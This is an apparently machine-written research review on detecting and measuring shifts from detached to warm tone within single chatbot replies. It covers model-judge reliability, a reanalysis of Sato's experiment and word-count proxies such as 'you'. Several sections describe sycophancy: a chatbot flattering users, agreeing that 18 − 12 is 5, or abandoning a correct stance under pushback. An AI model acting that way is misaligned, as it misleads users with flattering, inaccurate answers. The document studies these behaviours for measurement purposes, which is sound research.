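# How a chatbot's tone shifts from detached analysis to warmth within one reply, and how the shift is measured

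## What counts as a shift in tone within a reply

A shift in tone within a reply is a change in how detached or warm a chatbot's writing sounds between the earlier and later parts of one message. For example, a chatbot might answer a question about a mortgage by setting out the facts as a textbook would, then end by urging the reader to take care of themselves. Few researchers have measured such shifts directly. Most work on chatbot tone gives one score to a whole reply or follows a conversation over many replies, which reveals little about changes within a single reply. It remains unclear whether these shifts can be measured reliably, and whether a turn to warmth signals anything beyond style, such as the chatbot starting to tell users what they want to hear.

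### How a chatbot comes to write as it does

A chatbot runs on a language model, a large neural network that predicts text. The model takes in the text so far and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer version, repeating this to build the reply (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). In an example from their textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, "all" has a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", and once "all" is added, "the" has a probability of 0.77. By the time the model reaches an eighth sentence, its input includes the user's question and the first seven sentences, so one would expect a tone, once set, to continue by default.

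A model may start preparing a warm ending before writing it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. The researchers found internal activity for "rabbit", the word that would end the second line, before the model began that line. When they suppressed that activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) reports something similar for whole replies. Simple classifiers given only a model's internal activity at the prompt can predict features of the coming reply, such as its length. Neither experiment tested tone, and the text alone can't show whether a warm ending was in preparation from the first word or arose along the way.

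Prediction alone doesn't give a model a particular voice. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that the first phase of training, pre-training, teaches a model to simulate a huge number of characters, and that a second phase, post-training, refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. During post-training, developers give the model dialogues between a user and the Assistant and adjust it to make helpful and accurate replies more likely. This produces a default persona, the character the chatbot speaks as unless someone tells it to play another.

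A measurement of warmth needs a baseline for each model, because models' default personas differ. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared the default internal activity of three models with the activity associated with each of 240 character traits. Gemma 2 27B's default was close to "calm" and "methodical", while Llama 3.3 70B's was close to "patient", "diplomatic" and "supportive". A sentence that would be unusually warm for Gemma might therefore be ordinary for Llama. The comparison used averages over whole replies, so it describes a model's overall manner and can't show change within a reply.

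Researchers who want to score thousands of replies often use a model judge, a language model that scores text written by a model. The researcher gives it the criteria and a reply, and it returns a label or a number. Lu and colleagues, for instance, used one to sort replies by whether the model had taken on an assigned role fully, partly or not at all.

How well a model judges tone depends a lot on how narrowly its instructions define the job. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, object that judges scoring overall quality can leave social behaviour largely unspecified. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, tested how well a general-purpose GPT-5.4 judge picked out whole replies that people had labelled as praising the user too much. The judge scored 0.700, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Their own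 measure, which also took account of who the user was and how good the user's contribution was, scored 0.919 on the same task. That measure also relies on a model, to label the praise in each sentence, so the vague question seems to be more of a problem than the use of a model.

### Tone, warmth and an invented reply

*Tone* is how detached or warm a stretch of text sounds, apart from what it claims. *Warmth* is language that expresses care, closeness or personal interest in the reader. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) includes two instructions that illustrate the ends of this scale fairly well. The warm one tells a model to be "conversational, caring about how the person feels", and the detached one tells it to skip "greetings, compliments, small talk, feelings and moralising". The detached instruction also forbids the model to offer opinions or take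 sides, which concerns what a reply claims rather than its tone.

Tone can be separated from content in practice. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, took several thousand chatbot replies and produced a warmer version of each that was meant to communicate the same content. They then trained models on the warmer versions and measured the warmth of the output by how much more likely a text is to follow "The friend said" than "The stranger said". This measures closeness and gives one number per text.

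The remaining terms are easier to explain with an example, and this one is invented. A user asks whether to quit a job and open a café, and supplies some figures. The chatbot replies:

> Fitting out a small café would take about $14,000 of the $42,000 in savings, leaving $28,000. Rent, stock and wages would then cost about $9,000 a month, and takings in the first year would probably average about $5,000 a month. The remaining savings would cover the $4,000 monthly shortfall for seven months. I can tell how much this café means to you, and I know that's a hard number to read. I hope you'll be gentle with yourself while you think it over. I'm here whenever you'd like to go through your figures again.

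The first five sentences of the café reply don't mention the user, while the last three address the user as "you" and express concern. A reply's *tone level* is its overall warmth, which is middling here. Its *tone shift* is how much the tone changes between earlier and later parts, which is large here. Its *shift point* is where the tone changes, if there is a single such place, and here it falls between the fifth and sixth sentences. Sato (2025), in *Waking Up an AI*, drew much the same distinctions when instructing a model judge.

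A reply can have a high tone level without any shift. Suppose the café reply had opened with "I'm so glad you told me about this, and I want your $42,000 to last you", and had continued in that tone for eight sentences while including the same arithmetic. It would be far warmer than the original. A single score for the whole reply would reflect the extra warmth, but it wouldn't show that only the original changes tone partway through.

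An average also doesn't reflect the order of the sentences. In the table below, D is a detached sentence and W is a warm one. Each of the three replies has three warm sentences out of eight, so they have the same tone level if all the warm sentences are equally warm and all the detached ones equally detached.

| Arrangement | Order of sentences | Warm sentences in first half | Warm sentences in second half |
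|---|---|---|---|
| Café reply as written | D D D D D W W W | 0 | 3 |
| Warm part moved to the front | W W W D D D D D | 3 | 0 |
| Warm sentences scattered | D W D D W D W D | 1 | 2 |

Comparing the two halves of a reply tells these apart, but it can miss other changes in tone. If a reply has a friendly greeting, six dry sentences and a friendly sign-off, each half has one warm sentence, so the comparison finds no shift even though the tone has changed twice. Such a reply has no single shift point, and neither does one that grows slightly warmer with every sentence. Methods that rate each sentence can also lose the order. Vennemeyer and colleagues rate the praise in each sentence and then add up the ratings, so a compliment counts the same in the first sentence as in the last. The total suits their purpose, but it can't be used to find a shift.

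### Innocent causes of an apparent shift

Some changes of tone have an ordinary explanation, and the most common is probably a change of topic. The café reply moves from a budget to a person's feelings about a decision, and it is hard to write about those feelings without saying "you". A human accountant's tone would change there too. To argue that the shift involves more than topic, one could, for example, compare the passage about feelings with how the same model writes when the question is about feelings from the start.

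A conventional closing offer can also make a reply appear to shift in tone. The café reply ends with one, and *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) includes a reply about driverless cars that ends similarly, inviting the user to "please feel free to let me know" about any further topics. Because such an offer would fit the end of almost any reply, it is weak evidence about the tone of a particular one. Rereading the reply without the offer shows whether a shift remains. The café reply still has two warm sentences without its offer, so it still shifts, but less.

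Then there is layout. Marks and colleagues reproduce an answer by Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the question of why humans crave sugar. Most of it consists of headings and clipped bullet points about ripe fruit and dopamine. It ends in ordinary prose, with "we're surrounded by concentrated sugars" and a remark that "you're working against deeply wired instincts". The ending sounds more companionable than the lists. But full sentences have room for pronouns and verbs that a bullet point drops, the "you" here means anyone who eats sugar, and "our ancestors" and "your brain" had already turned up in the bullets. Nothing in the ending expresses care for the person asking. (Marks and colleagues cite the answer for another reason, as a case of a chatbot writing as though it had a human body.)

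### Warm wording, praise and a changed stance

Concern about sycophancy motivates much of this research. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces a popular definition to Sharma and colleagues, who define it as a model's tendency to give answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the capital of France and adds that it is probably London. Agreeing would be sycophantic. Other researchers include flattery, and a workable definition has to cover both, so *sycophancy* here means fitting a reply's stance or praise to what the user wants rather than to the evidence. The *stance* is the verdict or factual claim a reply makes, such as the seven months in the café reply.

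Under this definition, warmth alone is never sycophancy, and most specialists seem to lean the same way. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 106 experts to rate descriptions of chatbot behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Abandoning a correct position after the user pushes back got the highest rating. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while deference that shows only through tone or the avoidance of criticism averaged 0.21, close to neutral. The experts disagreed a good deal, so these averages are not a settled consensus. The ratings are also for kinds of behaviour in general and don't measure the effect of where in a reply the behaviour occurs.

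Warm wording, praise and a changed stance often arrive together, which makes them easy to confuse. Each can also occur alone. Here are four more invented sentences, any of which could follow the café reply's arithmetic in place of its warm ending:

| Invented ending | Warm wording | Praise | Changed stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take all the time you need, and look after yourself." | yes | no | no |
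| "The business plan is of exceptional quality." | no | yes | no |
| "On balance, the savings would last two years." | no | no | yes |
| "You're so gifted, and I just know your savings will last!" | yes | yes | yes |

Vennemeyer and colleagues define praise as a positive evaluation of the user's attributes, performance or products. "I understand why you feel that way" doesn't qualify because it evaluates none of these. Praise becomes sycophantic when it exceeds what the occasion warrants, which depends on the person. For example, cheering that is fine for a five-year-old who solves a simple sum would be excessive for an engineer. The second ending in the table is therefore sycophantic only if the business plan is mediocre.

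Identifying a change in stance requires a point of comparison. The third ending contradicts the reply's own arithmetic, so the change is visible in the reply itself. Usually it isn't, and researchers have to establish what the model would have answered without the user's influence. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) counted only questions that the model answered correctly when the prompt was neutral. In one of their examples, a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model answers "You are brilliant" before agreeing. The praise and the agreement are separate faults. By altering the models' internal activity, the researchers could raise or lower either one with little effect on the other.

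*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the manner of a reply can change considerably while its verdict stays the same. The study took comments from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had a model rewrite them to acknowledge the other person's view more generously. This kind of receptiveness is closely related to warmth. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but common measures of "social" sycophancy scored the rewritten comments, taken as wholes, as substantially more sycophantic. Those measures count things like validation and positivity, so a kinder way of saying "you were wrong" raises the score.

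There is still a case for the broader measures, because comfort can displace a correction, and a reader may remember the kindness but forget the warning. Li and colleagues address this with a three-part rule: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a hope; the reply moves toward it; and the move reduces accuracy, scrutiny or needed correction. A friendly tone alone does not meet the second condition. The café user gives a cue by hoping to open a café, but the reply acknowledges the hope without endorsing the plan, and it keeps the seven-month figure. If the warm sentences had replaced the arithmetic, the verdict under this rule could well be different.

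In Sun and Wang's example about driverless cars, the chatbot first calls the technology promising but difficult. The user objects that such cars are risky, and the next reply opens with "You are absolutely right, and what a thoughtful perspective!" and stays effusive to the end. The chatbot's stance changes between the two messages, but its tone hardly shifts within the second. A detector built to find replies that turn warm partway would flag the café reply, which is honest, but would not flag this one.

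## Asking another model to score the shift

One way to find out whether a reply changes tone is to ask another model. In *Waking Up an AI* (April 2025), Makoto Sato, a neuroscientist at Kanazawa University, had a model give each reply one score for how warm it was and another for how much it warmed up as it went on. The second score is an unusually direct attempt to measure tone shift within a reply. Sato also published the individual scores, so readers can check what conclusions the averages can support.

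### Sato's experiment

Sato wanted to test an idea from conceptual blending, the theory that people form new ideas by fusing distant ones. People tend to become more engaged when two remote concepts come together in a meaningful way, and a chatbot's tone might show something similar. The two concepts were traditional crafts and aperiodic tilings, which are patterns of tiles that never repeat. Sato wrote three prompts about them, each 49 or 50 tokens long, so that length couldn't explain a difference between the replies:

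- The *control* prompt asks, in dry technical language, what affects the quality of products that combine aperiodic tilings with craft methods.
- The *emotional fused* prompt describes craft pieces based on aperiodic patterns and asks how one might move someone "before it's even touched".
- The *emotional separate* prompt explains that the user loves tilings and the user's mother loves crafts, and asks the chatbot to explore each separately.

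The control prompt also combines the two concepts, so it differs from the emotional fused prompt mainly in its wording. The test of fusion is to compare the two emotional prompts.

Each trial began in a fresh session so that earlier messages couldn't affect the reply, a sensible precaution with an unusual persona. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) told three models to be sarcastic or cold, then gave them scripted conversations of 100 user messages. A model judge scored every reply on seven-point scales. The sarcastic persona's "inappropriate communication" fell by about 3 points in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini but barely fell in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cold persona's empathic language rose by 0.5 to 0.8 points in all three models. These changes across a conversation don't show what happens within a reply, but Sato's judges might well have rated a sarcastic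 persona as gentler if its replies had come from late in a long chat.

The replies came from "Monday", a sarcastic ChatGPT persona that OpenAI offered in voice and text. TechRadar's *I tried ChatGPT's new sarcastic voice, and it made me hate Mondays* compares it to a co-worker who is always sighing. *Imo the "Monday" April Fool's voice was kinda irresponsible*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes what Monday gave as its instructions, which include teasing users "like a fed-up friend who still shows up when it counts". A chatbot's account of its instructions can be wrong, but this one fits the replies that Sato printed. Monday's answer to the control prompt opens with "Okay, look at you with your artisanal geometry". It then gives six sections of technical advice, with jokes throughout, and ends by offering more help and suggesting that the user only wants to impress a committee. If the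 posted instructions are right, Monday mixes mockery and affection by design, so a reply that contains both is little evidence of how ChatGPT writes by default.

GPT-4o judged the replies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro served as a second judge. Each gave a reply two scores from 0 to 10. *Tone Phase* rates how rational or emotional the reply is overall, and the *Tsun-Dere* score rates how far it moves from coldness to affection. The second name comes from *tsundere*, a Japanese term for a fictional character who is harsh at first and gradually shows a warmer side. The term combines *tsun tsun* (aloof, standoffish) and *dere dere* (lovey-dovey). The judges also had to list emotional wording, identify the shift point if there was one, and quote passages as evidence.

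### What the judges reported

| Prompt | GPT-4o, level | GPT-4o, shift | Gemini, level | Gemini, shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.95 | 6.09 | 6.20 | 5.60 |
| Emotional fused | 6.09 | 7.41 | 8.00 | 7.96 |
| Emotional separate | 5.84 | 7.27 | 8.00 | 7.78 |

Both judges gave higher scores to the replies to the emotional prompts. Sato reports a p-value of 0.002 for the difference in GPT-4o's shift scores between the control and emotional fused prompts. This means if the prompts made no difference, a gap at least this large in the expected direction would turn up about twice in a thousand experiments.

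Fusing the concepts had no clear effect. GPT-4o's average shift score was 7.41 with fusion and 7.27 without it (p = 0.20), and Gemini's scores didn't differ reliably either. Sato concludes that current models may not reproduce the human response to a good conceptual blend. So the emotional wording of the prompts is the more likely cause of the higher scores, and the chatbots may simply have answered emotional messages more emotionally.

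Sato also reports that the judges were inconsistent about where the shift point lay, and that the level and shift scores were not clearly separate. Both problems look serious in the individual scores.

### Fifteen scores from three replies

GPT-4o produced fifteen shift scores for each prompt, but Monday wrote only three replies to each. GPT-4o scored every reply five times:

| Prompt | Reply | Five shift scores for the same text | Average |
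|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1 | 6.7, 6.4, 6.4, 6.5, 7.3 | 6.66 |
| Control | 2 | 3.7, 3.2, 8.4, 5.7, 3.7 | 4.94 |
| Control | 3 | 6.7, 6.8, 6.8, 6.8, 6.3 | 6.68 |
| Emotional fused | 1 | 7.3, 7.5, 6.8, 7.8, 6.8 | 7.24 |
| Emotional fused | 2 | 7.1, 8.4, 7.2, 7.4, 8.7 | 7.76 |
| Emotional fused | 3 | 7.4, 7.4, 7.4, 6.8, 7.1 | 7.22 |
| Emotional separate | 1 | 7.4, 7.8, 7.4, 7.4, 7.4 | 7.48 |
| Emotional separate | 2 | 7.5, 7.4, 7.1, 6.8, 6.7 | 7.10 |
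| Emotional separate | 3 | 7.2, 6.7, 7.3, 7.4, 7.5 | 7.22 |

GPT-4o gave the second control reply a 3.2 on one reading and an 8.4 on another. That 5.2-point range is about four times the average gap between the control and emotional fused prompts.

The fifteen scores are not independent evidence about the prompt, although the published p-value was calculated as if they were. Measuring three people's height five times each gives a more accurate height for each person, but the sample is still three people. Similarly, having the judge reread one reply shows how consistent its scores are, but gives no information about what Monday would write on another occasion.

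A fairer test first averages the five scores for each reply, which leaves three numbers per prompt. The published figure matches a one-tailed Welch test, which compares two averages without assuming that their scores are equally spread out and counts only differences in the expected direction. Running the same test on the reply averages gives a p-value of about 0.07 instead of 0.002 for the control against the emotional fused prompt, and about 0.09 instead of 0.004 for the control against the emotional separate prompt. Neither passes the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference in tone level between the control and the emotional fused prompt still passes, with a p-value of about 0.03 where Sato reports 0.006. These recalculations, and the others below from Sato's table, are this reference's own.

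There could still be an effect, because three replies per prompt are so few that the test could miss a large one. Each of the six replies to emotional prompts also had a higher average score than any of the three control replies, which would happen only once in 84 times if the replies were shuffled at random between the groups. So it seems likely that GPT-4o does give higher shift scores to Monday's replies to prompts like these. How much higher is very uncertain, because much of the gap comes from one control reply that GPT-4o scored inconsistently. Gemini's scores don't help much, since they cover only one reply per prompt and its five shift scores for the control reply ran from 2.5 to 7.5.

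A much larger study handled the same issue well. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) attempted 192,000 judgements of only 20 texts. They calculated their uncertainty by resampling the tasks, which had one text each, and said that how far their results might generalise depended on the number of tasks.

### Whether the judge measured a shift at all

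More replies would make the averages more reliable, but the shift score may still be a second measure of overall warmth. Across all 45 of GPT-4o's readings, the level and shift scores have a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean that they rise in perfect step. The uniformly warm version of the café reply should get a high level and a low shift. No reading in the table has that pattern, and all three that gave a level of 8 gave a shift above 8. Monday may never have written a uniformly warm reply. Giving the judge texts in which the changes in warmth are known in advance, including some that are equally warm throughout, would test whether it can score shift separately from level.

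The order of the judge's tasks may have added to the problem. The judge gave the shift score right after the level score, in the same response, so the first score could have biased the second towards it. Kapetanovic and colleagues found a related effect when they told judges that an earlier evaluation had given a text a low score. The earlier score was random, but seven of the eight models gave lower scores as a result, by as much as 0.71 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Warning the judge to ignore the earlier score didn't reduce the effect. However, the judges in that experiment were given the earlier score, so the finding only suggests that a score the judge has just written itself could have a similar effect.

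Sato's instructions to the judge were also leading. Naming the scale after a character who thaws leads the judge to expect a thaw, as does asking for a summary in terms of a "Tsun-Dere Curve Model". The wording was also jokey, and GPT-4o responded in the same tone. In one reading, it described a reply as "a Tsun shell with a Dere nougat center" and ended by offering to produce a version in "full 10/10 Dere mode". GPT-4o may have been continuing the joke as much as assessing the reply. The scale is also a poor fit for a shift from detached analysis to warmth, because its starting point, *tsun*, means prickly, and the arithmetic in the café reply is detached but not prickly.

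The judge's evidence doesn't always support its verdict. In one reading of a control reply, GPT-4o placed the shift point at the fourth of the six sections, where Monday remarks that "Not everyone's a geometry monk". It also quoted six other passages as signs of emotion or warmth. Three of these come before the shift point, including the opening line. If the reply already showed emotion or warmth in its opening line, it is hard to see what changed in the fourth section.

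In one reading with the emotional separate prompt, the judge placed the shift point exactly where the reply turns from tilings to the crafts that the user's mother loves. The user had asked for that change of topic, and it may be all the judge detected.

Sato used no human raters, so the study can't show whether readers would also feel these replies warming up or would find them equally sarcastic throughout. Repeating the study exactly has also become difficult. OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, although it would remain available to developers for the time being.

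*The Way We Prompt* (Sato, 2025), a follow-up review article, makes stronger claims but reports no new data. It describes shifts of this kind as repeatable "across models and sessions" and refers to systematic comparisons between models. Its most useful suggestion, which Sato leaves for future work, is to track a model's uncertainty about the next token as it writes. A change in uncertainty partway through a reply might mark a shift without the need for a judge model.

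### Bardol's three tones

*ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (Bardol, 2025) tests whether the tone of a question affects the tone of the answer. Bardol wrote neutral, positive and negative versions of 52 questions. For example, one neutral question is whether coffee improves concentration. The positive version presents this as obvious, and the negative version presents it as dubious. GPT-4 answered each of the 156 prompts once, in at most 100 words, and then rated its own answer as positive, negative or neutral. Bardol reports that negative prompts rarely got negative answers, and calls this "emotional rebound".

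The rating measured stance more than tone, because GPT-4 was asked whether its answer took an "affirmative, negative or neutral position on the question". A gentle explanation that coffee doesn't help would count as negative. The prompts have a similar problem, because calling a claim obvious expresses a belief as well as a mood. In Bardol's main table, half of the answers to positive prompts were positive, compared with 15.4% of the answers to neutral ones. That difference could be due to sycophancy, without any change in tone.

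Bardol's figures also contradict one another. The text says 14 of the 52 negative prompts got negative answers, but the table gives 11.5%, which is six. The text reports 21 negative answers in total, while the table implies 13. In the table for sensitive topics such as justice and drugs, 67% of negatively worded prompts got negative answers and none of the positively worded ones did, yet Bardol concludes that wording stops mattering on these topics. The study is a reasonable source of ideas, but its numbers are unreliable. It also rates each reply as a whole, so it couldn't have detected a shift within a reply.

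*The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) compared a model judge with human raters more carefully. It examined how emotional context affects six commercial models' endorsement of premature decisions, so it too concerns the stance of whole replies. The judge scored the replies, and two people who didn't know the model or the condition scored 72 of the same items. They ranked the items much as the judge did, with a rank correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.83 between the two people. But both gave scores about 24 points higher than the judge's. The judge's scores could therefore be used to tell which of two replies endorsed a decision more strongly, but its score for any single reply would mean little.

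### Consistent judges that disagree with experts

Sato's judge was inconsistent, which is a common problem. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) gave three open-weight models the same material three times with identical instructions. When the task was to choose the better of two conversations, even the most consistent judge reached the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. When the task was to check summaries for factual errors, taking the majority of three verdicts helped a little, raising one judge's accuracy from 69.8% to 72.3%. Turning off the randomness in a judge's output makes its verdicts repeatable, but that judge's accuracy was then 69.3%, slightly worse than in an ordinary single run. So Sato was right to collect several readings of each reply but should not have counted them as separate replies.

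A model acting as a judge can give the same wrong score every time, so *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures a judge's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with people.

Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, show how much a model's consistency across repeated scorings can differ from its agreement with experts. Fifteen counselling experts rated 18 simulated counselling sessions in Japanese, in which a model played both counsellor and client, from 1 to 5 for empathy, overall quality and three other features. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 then scored every session three times. Each score describes a whole conversation, so the study doesn't test whether judges can follow a change of tone inside a reply.

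The judges' empathy scores were consistent across repeated readings, with reliabilities between 0.84 and 0.93, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.5 gave an empathy score of 4 on every reading of the twelve sessions in which the counsellor followed a structured procedure, while the experts' averages for the two versions of that procedure were 3.20 and 3.12. On overall quality, all four judges scored the sessions higher than the experts did, by 1.17 to 1.93 points. In explaining their scores, the judges often praised respectful wording and orderly progress, while the experts complained of shallow emotional reflection. This is worrying for anyone measuring warmth, because it suggests that a judge may reward the conventional phrases of empathy wherever they appear.

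The experts are also an imperfect standard. Individual experts agreed poorly with one another, with reliabilities of 0.20 to 0.26 on four of the five features and 0.03 on the fifth. Their averages are much steadier on those four features, but some gaps between the judge and the panel may still come from error in the panel's scores.

A model judge can score empathy higher or lower than people do. In *EmplifAI* (2026), a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge gave dialogues by OpenAI's o3-pro a perfect average of 5 for general empathy, while crowd workers gave them 4.03. The judge gave dialogues by a weaker Japanese model 2.47 and the crowd workers gave them 3.27, so the judge exaggerated the difference between the two models. Perfect scores would cause particular trouble in a study of tone shift, because a reply that starts at the maximum can't score higher at the end. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to this problem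 in Sato's experiment, where it rated the emotional replies 8 on all ten readings.

### Narrower questions get better answers

There is also good evidence in favour of model judges, involving the same models that Sato used. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) collected 200 text conversations in which one person shares a problem and another offers support. Three experts, a group of crowd workers and three models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 21 specific questions about the support. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The median kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini. The crowd workers agreed with the experts much less.

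One of the questions, whether a response expresses or alludes to "warmth, compassion, concern, or similar feelings" towards the person seeking help, is very close to the definition of warmth used here. Gemini's agreement with the experts on this question was 0.64, compared with 0.35 to 0.56 between pairs of experts. Gemini did worse on a broader question about whether the responses showed an understanding of the person's feelings (0.35), and worse still at spotting responses that dismissed someone's emotions (0.17). The results suggest that an inability to recognise warm language didn't cause Sato's difficulties. Given a plain question and worked examples, these models can judge fairly dependably how warm a supportive response is. Kumar and colleagues didn't test whether the same holds for how much the warmth changes.

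*Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* adds some evidence that a model can score empathy in shorter texts. In this 2026 study of therapy sessions, a model's empathy scores for single utterances agreed well with human raters' scores, with reliabilities from 0.60 to 0.75. Reliability was lowest for emotional reactions, one of the two features on which the human raters also agreed least with each other.

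Examples seem to help judges in particular. *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (2026) uses GPT-4o to score the warmth of each reply, with instructions that contain sample replies for every band of the scale. The samples also let other researchers see what a given score is meant to represent. For each new reply, Reani and colleagues show their judge three similar replies, along with the scores and reasons that five people gave for each. On a separate set of replies, the judge's scores for empathic language had a correlation of 0.97 with the human average. For how humanlike a reply seemed, the correlation was only 0.54, and the human raters also agreed less with one another.

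These successes mostly concern averages or clearly defined features, and single replies are harder to score. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and model judges rated 300 individual samples of chatbot behaviour. Human and model ratings correlated at 0.60 for how guarded the chatbot was, but only 0.14 for how deferential it was. Agreement improved substantially when the researchers averaged the ratings for each of the 25 models. A model judge might therefore be able to show that one model's replies tend to warm up more than another's, but be unreliable about whether a particular reply does.

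A researcher could also avoid mentioning a shift to the judge. They could split the café reply after its fourth sentence, submit the halves in separate requests without revealing which came first, and ask only how warm each one is. The difference between the two scores would measure the shift. The first score couldn't influence the second, and the judge would have no cue to expect the reply to become warmer. People could rate the same halves as a check. However, splitting the reply removes context, and "I know that's a hard number to read" is harder to interpret without the number.

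## Counting the words that signal closeness

A program that counts words gives the same result every time it runs on a reply, unlike Sato's judge, and anyone can check the result by hand. But a marker such as "you" is only a proxy for warmth, and the same word can sound affectionate in one sentence and cold in the next. Researchers have applied word-based measures to single questions, whole replies and long conversations, but have used almost none of them to track tone within one reply.

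### The uses of "you"

"You" is the most obvious marker, but the word has several uses, and only some of them suggest closeness. The examples here are invented:

| Use | Example | Sign of warmth? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct address | "You have worked hard for this." | Usually |
| Instruction | "You then multiply the shortfall by twelve." | No |
| Generic | "You can't sell food without a licence." | Not by itself |
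| Teasing or hostile | "Oh good, you made another spreadsheet." | Depends on the relationship |
| Courtesy | "Thank you for the figures." | Slightly |
| Words for someone else | "Tell the landlord, 'You promised to fix the roof.'" | No |

There is good evidence that direct address makes writing feel more personal. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioral consequences of second-person pronouns in written communications between authors and reviewers*, studied the peer review of 13,359 scientific papers. When authors addressed reviewers as "you", the number of questions reviewers asked fell by about three more in the next round than it did for other authors. In an experiment with 1,601 people playing the reviewer, an otherwise identical response seemed more positive if it used "you", apparently because the exchange felt more personal and engaging. A raw count of "you" would wrongly include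 courtesies such as "thank you", which were the only uses in 37% of the 5,042 papers whose authors used the word.

The generic "you" refers to people in general. *An Annotated Dataset of Coreference in English Literature* (2019) gives an example from *Moby Dick*, in which the streets "take you waterward". Orvell, Kross and Gelman (2020) found in *"You" speaks to me* that passages highlighted by Kindle readers were substantially more likely to contain a generic "you" than comparable unhighlighted passages. In four experiments, ideas also resonated more with people when phrased with it. The researchers, quoted by Orvell's college, Bryn Mawr, credit both its power to generalise and "its ability to pull in the reader". The generic "you" expresses no care for the reader, so a chatbot could use it to sound more engaging without becoming any warmer.

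Language models can also mistake "you" for a sign of hostility. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had language models label comments on news sites for toxicity. Among comments that human raters considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those with no "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku flagged a comment recommending an "awesome article" to "you", but not the same comment with "they". It didn't show this bias in chatbot dialogues.

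Yue's study is still a useful warning, because the bias created a trend that wasn't there. Comments deeper in a thread address someone more often, so toxicity seemed to rise with depth in Haiku's labels, while it fell slightly in the human ones. Similarly, if chatbots tend to address the user near the end of a reply, any measure that overreacts to "you" will show their replies warming up even if their tone doesn't change. Yue rewrote each "you" in the third person, which removed two thirds of the false rise. One could make the same edit to the endings of chatbot replies and see how much of a measured shift remains.

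The café reply shows how much depends on phrasing. Its arithmetic contains no second-person words and its three warm sentences contain six, so a count detects the shift. But the chatbot could have written the arithmetic like this:

> You'd spend about $14,000 of your $42,000 on fitting out the café, which would leave you $28,000. You'd then pay about $9,000 a month in rent, stock and wages, and you'd probably take in about $5,000 a month in your first year. Your remaining savings would cover the $4,000 monthly shortfall for seven months.

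This version has seven second-person words, one more than the warm ending, though it expresses no more care than the original. Adjusting for length barely helps, since these words make up 13% of the passage and 14% of the ending. A count can also miss warmth, as in "There's no rush, and it's fine to feel disappointed", which is kind but doesn't contain "you".

### "We", names, contractions and closing questions

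An inclusive "we", as in "we can go through the figures together", suggests that the chatbot and the user are working together, but "we" can also express a reproach. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) studies chatbot advice on personal problems. In one of its examples, GPT-5.5 drafts what a user might say to a boyfriend who keeps making excuses. The draft begins with a validating phrase, "I understand you didn't mean to", and ends by warning him that "we're not solving anything". A count would register validation, "you" and "we" as signs of closeness to the user, although the passage is a complaint addressed to the boyfriend.

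Using someone's name also sounds personal, but a chatbot can do it only if it knows the name, so its absence means little. Contractions mostly indicate informality rather than closeness. The rewritten arithmetic has three, and the warm ending has four.

Many chatbots routinely end their replies with a question. In *HumT DumT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) cite an answer about a drug's dosage that ends "Got any other questions?" as an example of extremely human-like tone. When they trained a model to sound less human, its replies lost their pleasantries and follow-up questions, and some people found them clearer. It seems sensible to count a question as warm only if it is about the person ("How are you feeling about it?") and not the task ("Which of these costs is least certain?").

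### Word categories and LIWC

The best-known word counter is LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count). Its dictionary sorts words into categories such as personal pronouns, positive tone and conflict, and the program reports the percentage of a text's words in each. In the café reply, 6 of the 94 words are second-person words, or 6.4%. That figure doesn't show where the words occur, so the two parts of the reply have to be scored separately, which gives 0% and 14%.

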